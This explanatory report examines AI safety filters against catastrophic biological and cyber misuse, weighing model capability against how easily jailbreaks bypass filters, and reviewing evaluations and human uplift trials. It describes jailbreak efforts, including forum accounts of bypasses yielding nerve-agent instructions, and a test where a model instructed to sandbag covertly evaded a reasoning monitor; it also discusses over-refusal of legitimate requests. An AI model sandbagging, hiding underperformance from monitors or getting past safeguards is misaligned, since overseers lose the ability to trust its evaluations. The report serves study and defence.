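# Safety Filters and Catastrophic Misuse: Weighing What a Model Can Do Against How Easily Its Filters Are Bypassed

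## What safety filters and capability thresholds are

A safety filter is a part of an AI system meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. Some filters are built into the model through refusal training, in which the developer teaches it to decline such requests. Others are classifiers, separate models that check users' inputs or the main model's outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. The most important filters guard against catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous models, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

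A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards include filters, monitoring, account bans, identity checks and limits on who gets access. A developer therefore has to measure both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### One request, step by step

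Most people use these models as a hosted service, sending text to a model that runs on the developer's computers and getting text back. Someone with an ordinary account might ask for help with a step in making a biological weapon. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the obstacles that a hypothetical developer, modelled on the leading companies, would put in that person's way.

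An input classifier runs on every message, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs the incident. If it misses a harmful request, the model's refusal training should lead it to decline. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the reply. Over time, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a person reviews the logged incidents and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name.

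The input and output classifiers each catch attacks that the other can miss. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the output classifier handles many of the common attacks, as one would expect, since any successful attack must end with the model producing harmful text. The input classifier is meant to catch attempts to evade the output classifier. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds classifiers that judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, since a reply can look innocent when read alone. It also reduces the computation needed by running a lighter check on every message and using a large classifier only on what that check flags. OpenAI does something similar in biology, where a fast first classifier determines only whether the content concerns biology.

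OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "defence in depth" for layered safeguards in which no single layer has to be perfect. If one layer fails, others prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. This works only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same requests, so a user who gets past one may get past both. For this reason, OpenAI trained its flagship model's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

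A filter that blocks every doubtful request will also block harmless ones, because they look a lot like harmful ones. Each of these mistakes, called a false positive, denies someone legitimate help. On OpenAI's test prompts in biology, the share of the most severe requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, to 99.8% for Astra, while wrongful refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, but the two typically rise together. In cybersecurity, the wrongly blocked requests often come from defenders. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before release, that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

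All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer has no account to ban and can't ensure that users run the classifiers. Only the refusal training is part of the downloaded model, and users can try to remove it with further training.

### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its filters should have blocked. Some bypasses give access to far more of this help than others.

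A bypass can be narrow or universal. Suppose an AI homework tutor is meant to give hints but never answers. One pupil discovers that it gives the answer to a particular geometry problem if she asks about the diagram. Her bypass is narrow because it works only on that problem. Another pupil finds a form of words that he can paste above any question, in any subject, to get the full answer. His bypass is universal, and once he shares it, the whole class can use it.

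Clymer and colleagues define the universal kind strictly: a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt which draws the same answer as unrestricted access would. The UK government's testing body uses a looser definition in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, where a universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. (By that definition its testers found one in every system they tried.)

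The distinction matters because a serious attack usually takes many answers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a filter catches only one harmful request in five, at random. Someone who needs twenty answers has a 0.8^20, or about 1%, chance of getting them all without being caught. Even a poor filter is then a fairly serious obstacle when combined with a good log. With a universal bypass, the calculation no longer holds, because the requests don't succeed or fail independently, and the method that gets the first one through also works for the other nineteen.

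A successful bypass doesn't establish that anyone is in danger, because the model may answer a forbidden question badly. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't cover whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Why developers test the model without its filters

A developer can find out what a bypass would yield by testing the model without its filters. The unfiltered model, which developers also call "helpful-only" or "pre-mitigation", is the same model without refusal training or classifiers. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract.

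Testing the finished product would make it hard to tell whether a model is unable to help or is refusing to. For example, OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on laboratory knowledge whose absence usually slows biological work. Experts' consensus answers score 80%, which OpenAI uses as its warning line. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many of the questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%. The model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so its true score lies between the two figures, and OpenAI treats the higher one as a deliberately cautious upper bound. Testing a helpful-only version removes most of this guesswork.

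Testing a model without its filters sometimes shows that it lacks a dangerous capability. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the fully trained version refused to try, and the unfiltered, helpful-only version fell well short of running one autonomously. Even an attacker who bypassed every refusal would not have had a model that could run the campaign autonomously.

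A developer can add or remove a filter without changing the model's weights. Anthropic offers one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has additional safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that don't trigger its classifiers, but drops to roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, on tasks that do.

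Even testing a model without its safety filters can underestimate the danger. People keep finding better ways to prompt a model and better tools to connect to it, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world.

### Thresholds, uplift and baselines

Thresholds determine what a developer must do in response to these test results. OpenAI has two for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

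| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |

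The developer must have strong safeguards in place before releasing a model at High, and during development as well for a model at Critical. It can still release a model that crosses either threshold, but must first show that it has the required safeguards. OpenAI, for example, released Astra after placing it at Critical for cyber.

These definitions rely on the idea of uplift, which is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success over what the attacker could do without it. If a group would succeed one time in a thousand on its own and three times in a thousand with the model, the uplift is two in a thousand. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has measured real ones for mass-casualty attacks. A model can therefore be very good at biology and still add very little uplift if the people who might misuse it could already get the same help elsewhere.

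How much uplift a model gives an attacker depends on the baseline, which is what the attacker can already do with search engines, other models and existing tools. Developers and analysts don't all use the same baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the model with whatever the attacker has now. By 2026 that includes several years' worth of other AI models. The same model will tend to show more uplift against the older baseline, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

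### Who the attackers are

Uplift also depends on who is asking. CSIS distinguishes between novices, trained experts, well-equipped organisations and states, and compares each harmful outcome to a gate whose height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how severe it would be. Each attacker already has part of a ladder, made of money, skill, materials, staff and equipment. A model adds rungs, but how many it adds matters less than whether the ladder then reaches the top of the gate.

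A state weapons programme may already have most of the capabilities it needs, and a model mainly saves it time. An organised group might have money and people but lack a particular specialist. A trained individual knows how to do part of the job and could use a model to cover fields they never studied. A novice has the most information to gain but also lacks the most of everything else the work requires. OpenAI's list also includes autonomous AI agents and insiders, who already have legitimate access to dangerous materials or systems.

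Novices get most of the attention, partly because there are so many potential ones, but definitions of the term differ. Clymer and colleagues mean someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, while OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A recent biology graduate is a novice by OpenAI's definition but arguably not by the first, so anyone claiming that a model "does not help novices" needs to define the term.

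### Why biological and cyber misuse differ

A person with perfect instructions for a biological weapon still needs the materials, a laboratory, and probably months of physical work in which things go wrong for reasons that aren't written down anywhere. Evidence so far suggests a wide gap between planning such work and carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that access to models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later ones.

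Computer attacks have no such gap, or a much smaller one, because the model's output can be the weapon itself and a model with the right tools can use it. In a supervised laboratory test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, with no expert guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A real operation would also involve choosing a victim, getting access and staying hidden, but nobody would have to grow a biological agent.

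The difference affects how useful a bypass is to an attacker. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help as problems come up. Each request gives the filters and account reviewers another chance to catch the attacker. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and it is weaker for an expert who needs only one missing piece. In cyber, OpenAI has to account for a user who spreads individually permissible steps over several sessions or accounts and then combines them into something harmful. It prioritizes bypasses that people can reuse broadly, but it also tracks narrow ones that unlock a consequential step, since one step may be enough. There may also be little time to notice and ban the user before the damage occurs.

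If skilled testers can get past every safety filter, do the filters still matter, and does the answer depend on what the model can do?

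## Two arguments about how much a bypass matters

People give opposite answers about how much a bypass matters, depending on whether they first consider the model or the attacker. If the model has no dangerous ability, an attacker gains nothing by getting past its filters. But if an attacker lacks only knowledge that the model has, the filter may be what stops them. Each conclusion follows fairly well from its premises, so most of the disagreement is about whether the premises hold for a particular model.

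### The argument that a bypass adds no risk

1. An attacker can cause a catastrophe with a model only by getting some capability from it that they would otherwise lack.
2. This model, even without its filters, adds nothing to the baseline.
3. Therefore, bypassing its filters adds no risk.

The first premise leaves out motive. Someone has to decide to carry out an attack, and a model might affect that decision without teaching them anything new. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, raised this possibility in October 2026. She recalled watching models answer questions about biological attacks fluently and confidently, which might encourage someone even if every fact were already in a library. A defender of the argument can reply that encouragement is also uplift, since an attack can't succeed unless someone attempts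 it. That reply preserves the premise but makes the next one harder to establish, because a test of biological knowledge doesn't measure encouragement.

The second premise is hard to prove for any strong model. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on its rules for dangerous models, describes the problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about the latest version of those rules. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a lot of work, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. Someone who believes the argument can answer that it applies only to models well below the grey zone. A model that fails easy questions any attacker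 would need answered probably can't help much, so the premise is safe to assume for such models.

The premise could also be true of a powerful model if another model already offers the same help, because an attacker who can use the model with the weakest safeguards gains little by bypassing a stronger filter on an equally capable one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", and it found the price of defeating the safeguards alarmingly low in two of its four cases. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others' models. If they all do, none of them has a reason to build a good filter, and together they create the baseline that each uses as an excuse. The argument can then be correct about each model individually while the total risk keeps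 growing.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion covers only the model in question. A technique that works on a weak model may also work on its stronger successor, especially if the developer reuses the same filters, so the developer has a reason to fix the bypass even if it does no harm today.

### The argument that the filter may be what stops an attack

1. The unfiltered model gives some people a capability beyond the baseline.
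2. Some would-be attackers have everything else they need and lack only that capability.
3. The other barriers in their way may fail.
4. Therefore, the filter may be what stops them, and a bypass could lead to a catastrophe.

In biology the first premise is contested, partly because the laboratory trial mentioned earlier found no significant benefit from access to models. The usual reply is that models have since improved. Experts have disagreed about the timing for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that a model might be able to guide someone through the design of a lethal pathogen by 2025 or 2026 (War on the Rocks, 2026). The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that limitations at the time ruled out designing a pandemic pathogen in the near term. In August 2026 Guerra told Axios that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous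 thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The premise is easier to defend in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has placed a model at its Critical threshold.

The premise about attackers has the least evidence. David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that nobody can still doubt that people will try to misuse AI. He bases this on a report in which Anthropic described attempts it had detected and disrupted. But the biological cases involved researchers whose work could have had good or harmful uses, and Anthropic could report only the cases it noticed. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, observe that leading developers and government testing institutes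 now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. This is an informed judgement rather than a count of attackers. None of these sources identifies a person who had the intent, laboratory, materials and skill and lacked only an answer from a model.

But the argument may not need a condition as strict as "lack only that." Someone with several gaps might fill two of them from a model and the rest with money or patience, and a better model leaves fewer gaps to fill by other means. The most plausible case is probably a trained individual who needs help with unfamiliar fields. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state.

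### Is the filter the last line of defence?

The premise about other barriers depends on what those barriers are. In biology, a filter acts near the beginning of an attack. After getting information, the attacker still has to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra wants to create friction along this whole path and lists four kinds of defence:

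- managing access to information, which includes model filters and schemes that give vetted scientists more access than the public;
- keeping dangerous materials, above all DNA and RNA, away from people who would misuse them;
- detecting misuse early, through real-time monitoring;
- responding quickly to an attack and working out who did it, so that fewer people attempt one.

Most of this lies outside the model, and the control of materials and the response to an attack come after the attacker has got an answer. A filter is therefore not the "last line of defence" against a biological weapon in the order of events, though it could still be the last defence that works if the others fail.

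Companies make DNA to order, and gene synthesis screening checks those orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage choke point because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on this material and few companies can make the complex kinds. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The other 20% matter less if attackers can't tell which companies screen.

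Screening is a real barrier with large gaps, and sources disagree about how well it works now. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes significant progress, including several new screening tools. War on the Rocks considers it indisputable that screening is failing against current AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* names model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as the two critical choke points, and judges existing American measures ill-equipped to prevent AI-enabled biological threats.

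The gaps are partly due to AI itself. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. A filter that refuses to help design such sequences therefore also protects the screening that comes later. If an attacker gets past the filter, the next barrier may be weaker as a result, and anyone who multiplies the barriers' chances of failure as if they were independent will underestimate the chance that all of them fail. The commission concludes that companies must keep hardening their filters and that even hardened filters aren't sufficient.

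Guerra thinks that early detection and attribution might deter a state, which has a lot to lose if others can prove what it did. They would presumably be much less of a deterrent to someone who expects to die in the attack, and a rapid response limits the harm without preventing it. The filter is therefore most useful against lone actors, because deterrence is least reliable against them. Cyberattacks involve fewer physical steps at which anyone could intervene, so the phrase "last line of defence" is closer to true for them.

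### Does safety belong to the model at all?

A more general objection to relying on filters is that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, start with the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or file. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

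They say the same of biological weapons. In their view, the information is already on the internet, the hard parts are obtaining materials and working with them safely, and most of the questions an attacker would have concern synthetic biology in general. To be certain of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could serve a disinformation campaign, because the attacker could ask it for accurate summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

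Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners that catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also want developers to judge a release by its marginal risk over a baseline, as in the first argument. They make exceptions for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and they don't claim that refusal training is useless.

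The essay's strongest point against the second argument is that an attacker might never need a bypass. Someone who can break a project into innocent questions gets help from a model whose filters are working perfectly. However, much of what developers now call safeguards is outside the model. Monitoring an account and checking who owns it supply context that a single message lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it far easier to identify malicious use afterwards, from hundreds of queries, than to judge each query as it arrives.

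The harm from refusing too much also varies by subject. Few people would use a model that refused to write emails. Far fewer people need advanced help with pathogens than with emails, so a developer can block many harmless requests about pathogens without losing many users. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this in a footnote about nude images, where they accept blanket refusal as a worthwhile tradeoff even though the model has no way to verify consent. Anthropic has done something similar in biology, which restricts legitimate scientists too. According to Axios, general users of its most capable model don't get protein design and other research capabilities.

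Their preferred defences are expensive too. An email scanner is cheap, but defending against a pandemic takes vaccines, surveillance and hospitals, and the essay concedes that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. This seems right for catastrophic misuse, but it leaves open how much a filter is worth if someone can get past it in a day or two.

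### Ten hours of bypass work

Readers of Karnofsky's post argued about how much a bypass matters. Karnofsky had counted Anthropic's resistance to bypasses as a partial success of its policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that basically all models could be bypassed with roughly ten hours of effort, and cited a team that had got a model to produce instructions for sarin, a nerve agent. Since a biological weapons project takes vastly longer than ten hours, he thought anyone serious would be at most slightly inconvenienced. He put the chance that bypassing would remain no more than a moderate obstacle at 75% or higher, but added that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about it and might be wrong.

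Habryka was talking about narrow bypasses. He accepted that nobody had published a universal bypass that was easy to develop, and that the procedure the AI Security Institute published took many months of work. But a weapons project doesn't need access to every forbidden subject, so he thought the relevant comparison was the effort needed to get particular questions answered.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, objected that sarin is a chemical weapon, while a footnote to Anthropic's announcement had limited its claim of protection to biological weapons. He guessed that comparable help with dangerous pathogens would be significantly harder to get, especially past the classifiers of 2026, and asked for evidence that anyone could get it without an extremely large effort. He conceded that Anthropic's focus on universal bypasses wasn't well justified against attackers who have their own bypass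 specialists. Habryka replied that he had considered the sarin case to be such evidence and would think about it further.

A member of the team behind the sarin result then agreed with Thomas and said the team had missed the footnote. The team member added that they had later found a way past the biological filters as well. This took about 40 person-hours and produced a general method that worked in a range of settings. The team reported it and the developer patched it, but the team member didn't know how likely it was that more such weaknesses remained.

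Other commenters raised problems for the attacker that a count of hours leaves out. One pointed out that finding a narrow bypass takes many suspicious queries, which monitoring is more likely to catch than a single one. Another asked whether an attacker would know that an answer was right. If repeated attempts produce different procedures, someone who needed the model's help may be unable to tell which one works, and testing them could be dangerous or attract attention.

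The worry that an attacker will get wrong answers used to have better support. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI describes ETH Zurich research in which accuracy fell by up to 92% when researchers bypassed a model's training to refuse mathematics. More recent work by Anthropic found that this loss had almost disappeared in newer models, and Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on it for safety. An attacker may still be unable to check an answer, but the answer is now more likely to be correct.

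The 40-hour figure does little to weaken Habryka's argument, because 40 hours is one working week and a serious project would take far longer. Two other details weaken it more. The testers were experienced, so a novice might need much longer or fail altogether. And after the patch, anyone halfway through a project who relied on that method would have had to find another. Thomas's point about scope is fair, but it defends Anthropic's claim more than it reassures anyone worried about nerve agents. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards describes the standard as robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model by individuals, and a week's work by skilled people looks like a persistent attempt.

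### Where the two sides disagree

Habryka claimed that the filter was too weak to matter, not that the models were harmless. His position is easy to confuse with the argument that a bypass adds no risk, but a filter that weak would be a more serious problem on a dangerous model than on a harmless one.

| | Bypass easy | Bypass hard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability low | An attacker gains almost nothing. The developer learns what to fix before a stronger model arrives. | The filter protects against very little and still blocks some harmless requests. |
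| Capability high | The filter stops casual users and delays others slightly. Safety depends on monitoring and on barriers outside the model. | The filter may stop many lone attackers and delay skilled ones. It does little against states. |

Suppose testers announce an easy way to bypass a new model's filter. People who think the bypass doesn't matter place the model in the top left cell, and people who are alarmed place it in the bottom left. They agree about the bypass but disagree about the model's capability, so to settle the disagreement they need tests of the unfiltered model rather than further attempts to break the filter.

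Habryka and Thomas were arguing about the two bottom cells. Both took dangerous capability seriously but disagreed about whether the biological filters are easy or hard to bypass. Further attempts to break the filters could help settle this, but it is difficult partly because "easy" depends on the attacker. A filter that takes ten hours to bypass may deter someone acting on impulse but not a group that has planned for a year. The top right cell causes the least argument, apart from complaints about blocked requests.

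### Why the first argument expires

The claim that a model adds nothing to the baseline is true only of a particular model at a particular time. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little cybersecurity risk in automated vulnerability finding. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. Both judgements may have been correct at the time. The change in biology was smaller. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer say confidently that its model added little risk, although nobody had shown that it added much. A developer that relies on low capability therefore has to make the case again for each new model, and should expect it to fail at some point without clear warning.

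But the baseline also rises. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, an older hosted model that used to add uplift may no longer add any, and the first argument applies to it again. This doesn't make anyone safer, because attackers can now get the same help from the open-weight model without facing any filter.

Because the argument holds only temporarily, a developer may have reason to build filters for models that don't yet need them. Karnofsky explains that this takes much more than inventing a good classifier. Anthropic had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap and fast, adapt its production systems as the classifiers changed, answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies offering its models ran the same checks. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their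 own opinions about what was dangerous. He describes the result as "muscles" that could be useful later against worse kinds of misuse.

Some evidence suggests that a developer's effort affects how hard its filters are to bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports that a bypass took about ten minutes on one model and over seven hours on another released six months later. The speaker attributes the difference to effort and investment rather than to smarter models. If that is right, a developer can't expect its filters to improve just because its models become more capable. The speaker's team still bypassed the filters on every model it tested.

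Attacking a weak model can be informative too. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking testers whether someone can misuse a model is pointless, because the answer is always yes. They want red teams to find out how much of an attack the latest models can automate, so that defenders learn about it early. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may have to admit that its own product enables it.

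Practice takes staff time that a developer could spend on something else, and it blocks legitimate users. Habryka thought it strange to count resistance to bypasses among the policy's successes, because he believed the filters made no substantial difference to any serious attack and weren't on course to. Karnofsky counts it as a partial success but is uncertain whether it was worth the energy it took.

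## Testing what the unfiltered model adds to an attacker's means

Developers test what a model could do without its filter in four ways: questions about dangerous knowledge, troubleshooting problems, tasks for AI agents, and controlled trials with people. The tests later in this list cost more and more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do. In biology, trials in which people worked in a real laboratory have given the least alarming results. Either the cheaper tests overestimate the danger, or the laboratory trials are too small and too old to detect it.

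### Knowledge questions and troubleshooting problems

Most knowledge tests are multiple choice. According to OpenAI, Astra scores 84.8% on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous capabilities. A high score shows that the model has the facts, but an attacker might find the same facts in a textbook, and answering a question about a procedure is much easier than completing it.

These tests also become less useful as models improve and questions leak. Once every strong model passes a test, it can't show which of them is more dangerous. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests it uses to judge whether Astra could help a novice have reached that point, and may retire them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from two public tests, and a few participants found the questions posted in full online, where a model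 may have been trained on the answers.

Solutions to troubleshooting problems are harder to look up than textbook facts, so a test of troubleshooting is better evidence of practical help. The Virology Capabilities Test covers the practical difficulties that come up in virology experiments, and Zhang and colleagues note that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within the experts' own specialities. But experts wrote the questions, using the right terms and including the details that matter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong. A high score is therefore probably better evidence of what a trained biologist could gain than of what a beginner could.

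### Agent tasks

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which must do the work with tools instead of describing it, on tasks that need both biology and software skills. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In a physical test, o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, wrote a protocol for assembling DNA and successfully ran it on a liquid-handling robot. This weakens the assumption that a lack of hands-on skill will always stop an attacker, at least one who has such a robot. But the test covered only one well-defined procedure, and a weapons project consists of many procedures that depend on each other.

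In cybersecurity, an agent test can come very close to the harm itself. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also had Astra attack a hardened operating system, where it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

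OpenAI ran the V8 test with the access it gives to vetted defenders, not with the default product. The scores therefore describe what someone might be able to do after bypassing the filters. That is the right thing to measure here, but the scores don't describe what an ordinary customer gets.

### Why a low score may mean little

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

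Refusals distort scores even when elicitation is good, because testers count them in different ways. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, to be cautious. *ABC-Bench* leaves refused tasks out of the analysis. Zhang and colleagues gave refusals zero when they tested models alone on long virology tasks. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 70 right. It scores 72% by OpenAI's method, 60% if refusals are left out and 42% if they count as failures. A reader who compares scores from different reports without checking how each counted refusals could easily conclude that one model is weaker than another when it only refuses more often.

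A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. But they make a low score on a dangerous-capability test harder to trust than it was a year ago.

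A high score can overstate a model's ability, mainly when the test questions have leaked into its training data. A low score can mislead for more reasons, and a determined attacker would fix several of them, such as a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time. OpenAI says testers should match their effort to the access an attacker will have, and should retrain the model if the company plans to release its weights.

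### A trial with 153 novices

None of these tests involves a person trying to do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran the largest and longest trial of people attempting it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to complete five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to deliver genes. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

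The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Before the assignment, everyone received safety training and a four-hour course in using AI models. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them how to use the equipment or do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their safety classifiers but kept their refusal training, so they weren't entirely unfiltered.

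The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results slightly favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

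After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made novices less likely to succeed. This analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because they didn't plan it in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

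### What the trial leaves open

The trial's finding of no significant difference offers little reassurance, because the trial could not reliably have detected a dangerous one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

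So the trial doesn't show that the models helped, but it doesn't rule out that they helped a lot. For these people and these models, a gain of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task would be surprising. Whether doubling a novice's chances is dangerous depends on how many people try and how likely they were to succeed without a model, and the trial wasn't designed to measure either.

A real attacker might get less from the models than the participants did, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker might also get more, because participants could work only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

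The larger problem is that the trial used older models, and no published laboratory trial seems to have used models from 2026. OpenAI refers to its own earlier laboratory studies and says that further ones might change its view of Astra in biology. Until someone runs a trial with newer models, anyone who cites this one as evidence about a current model is assuming that a year of progress made no difference to laboratory results.

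### Why people do better at a desk

The results look very different when the task is done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those who could use several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI for four of the tests, and novices with models outscored those experts on three.

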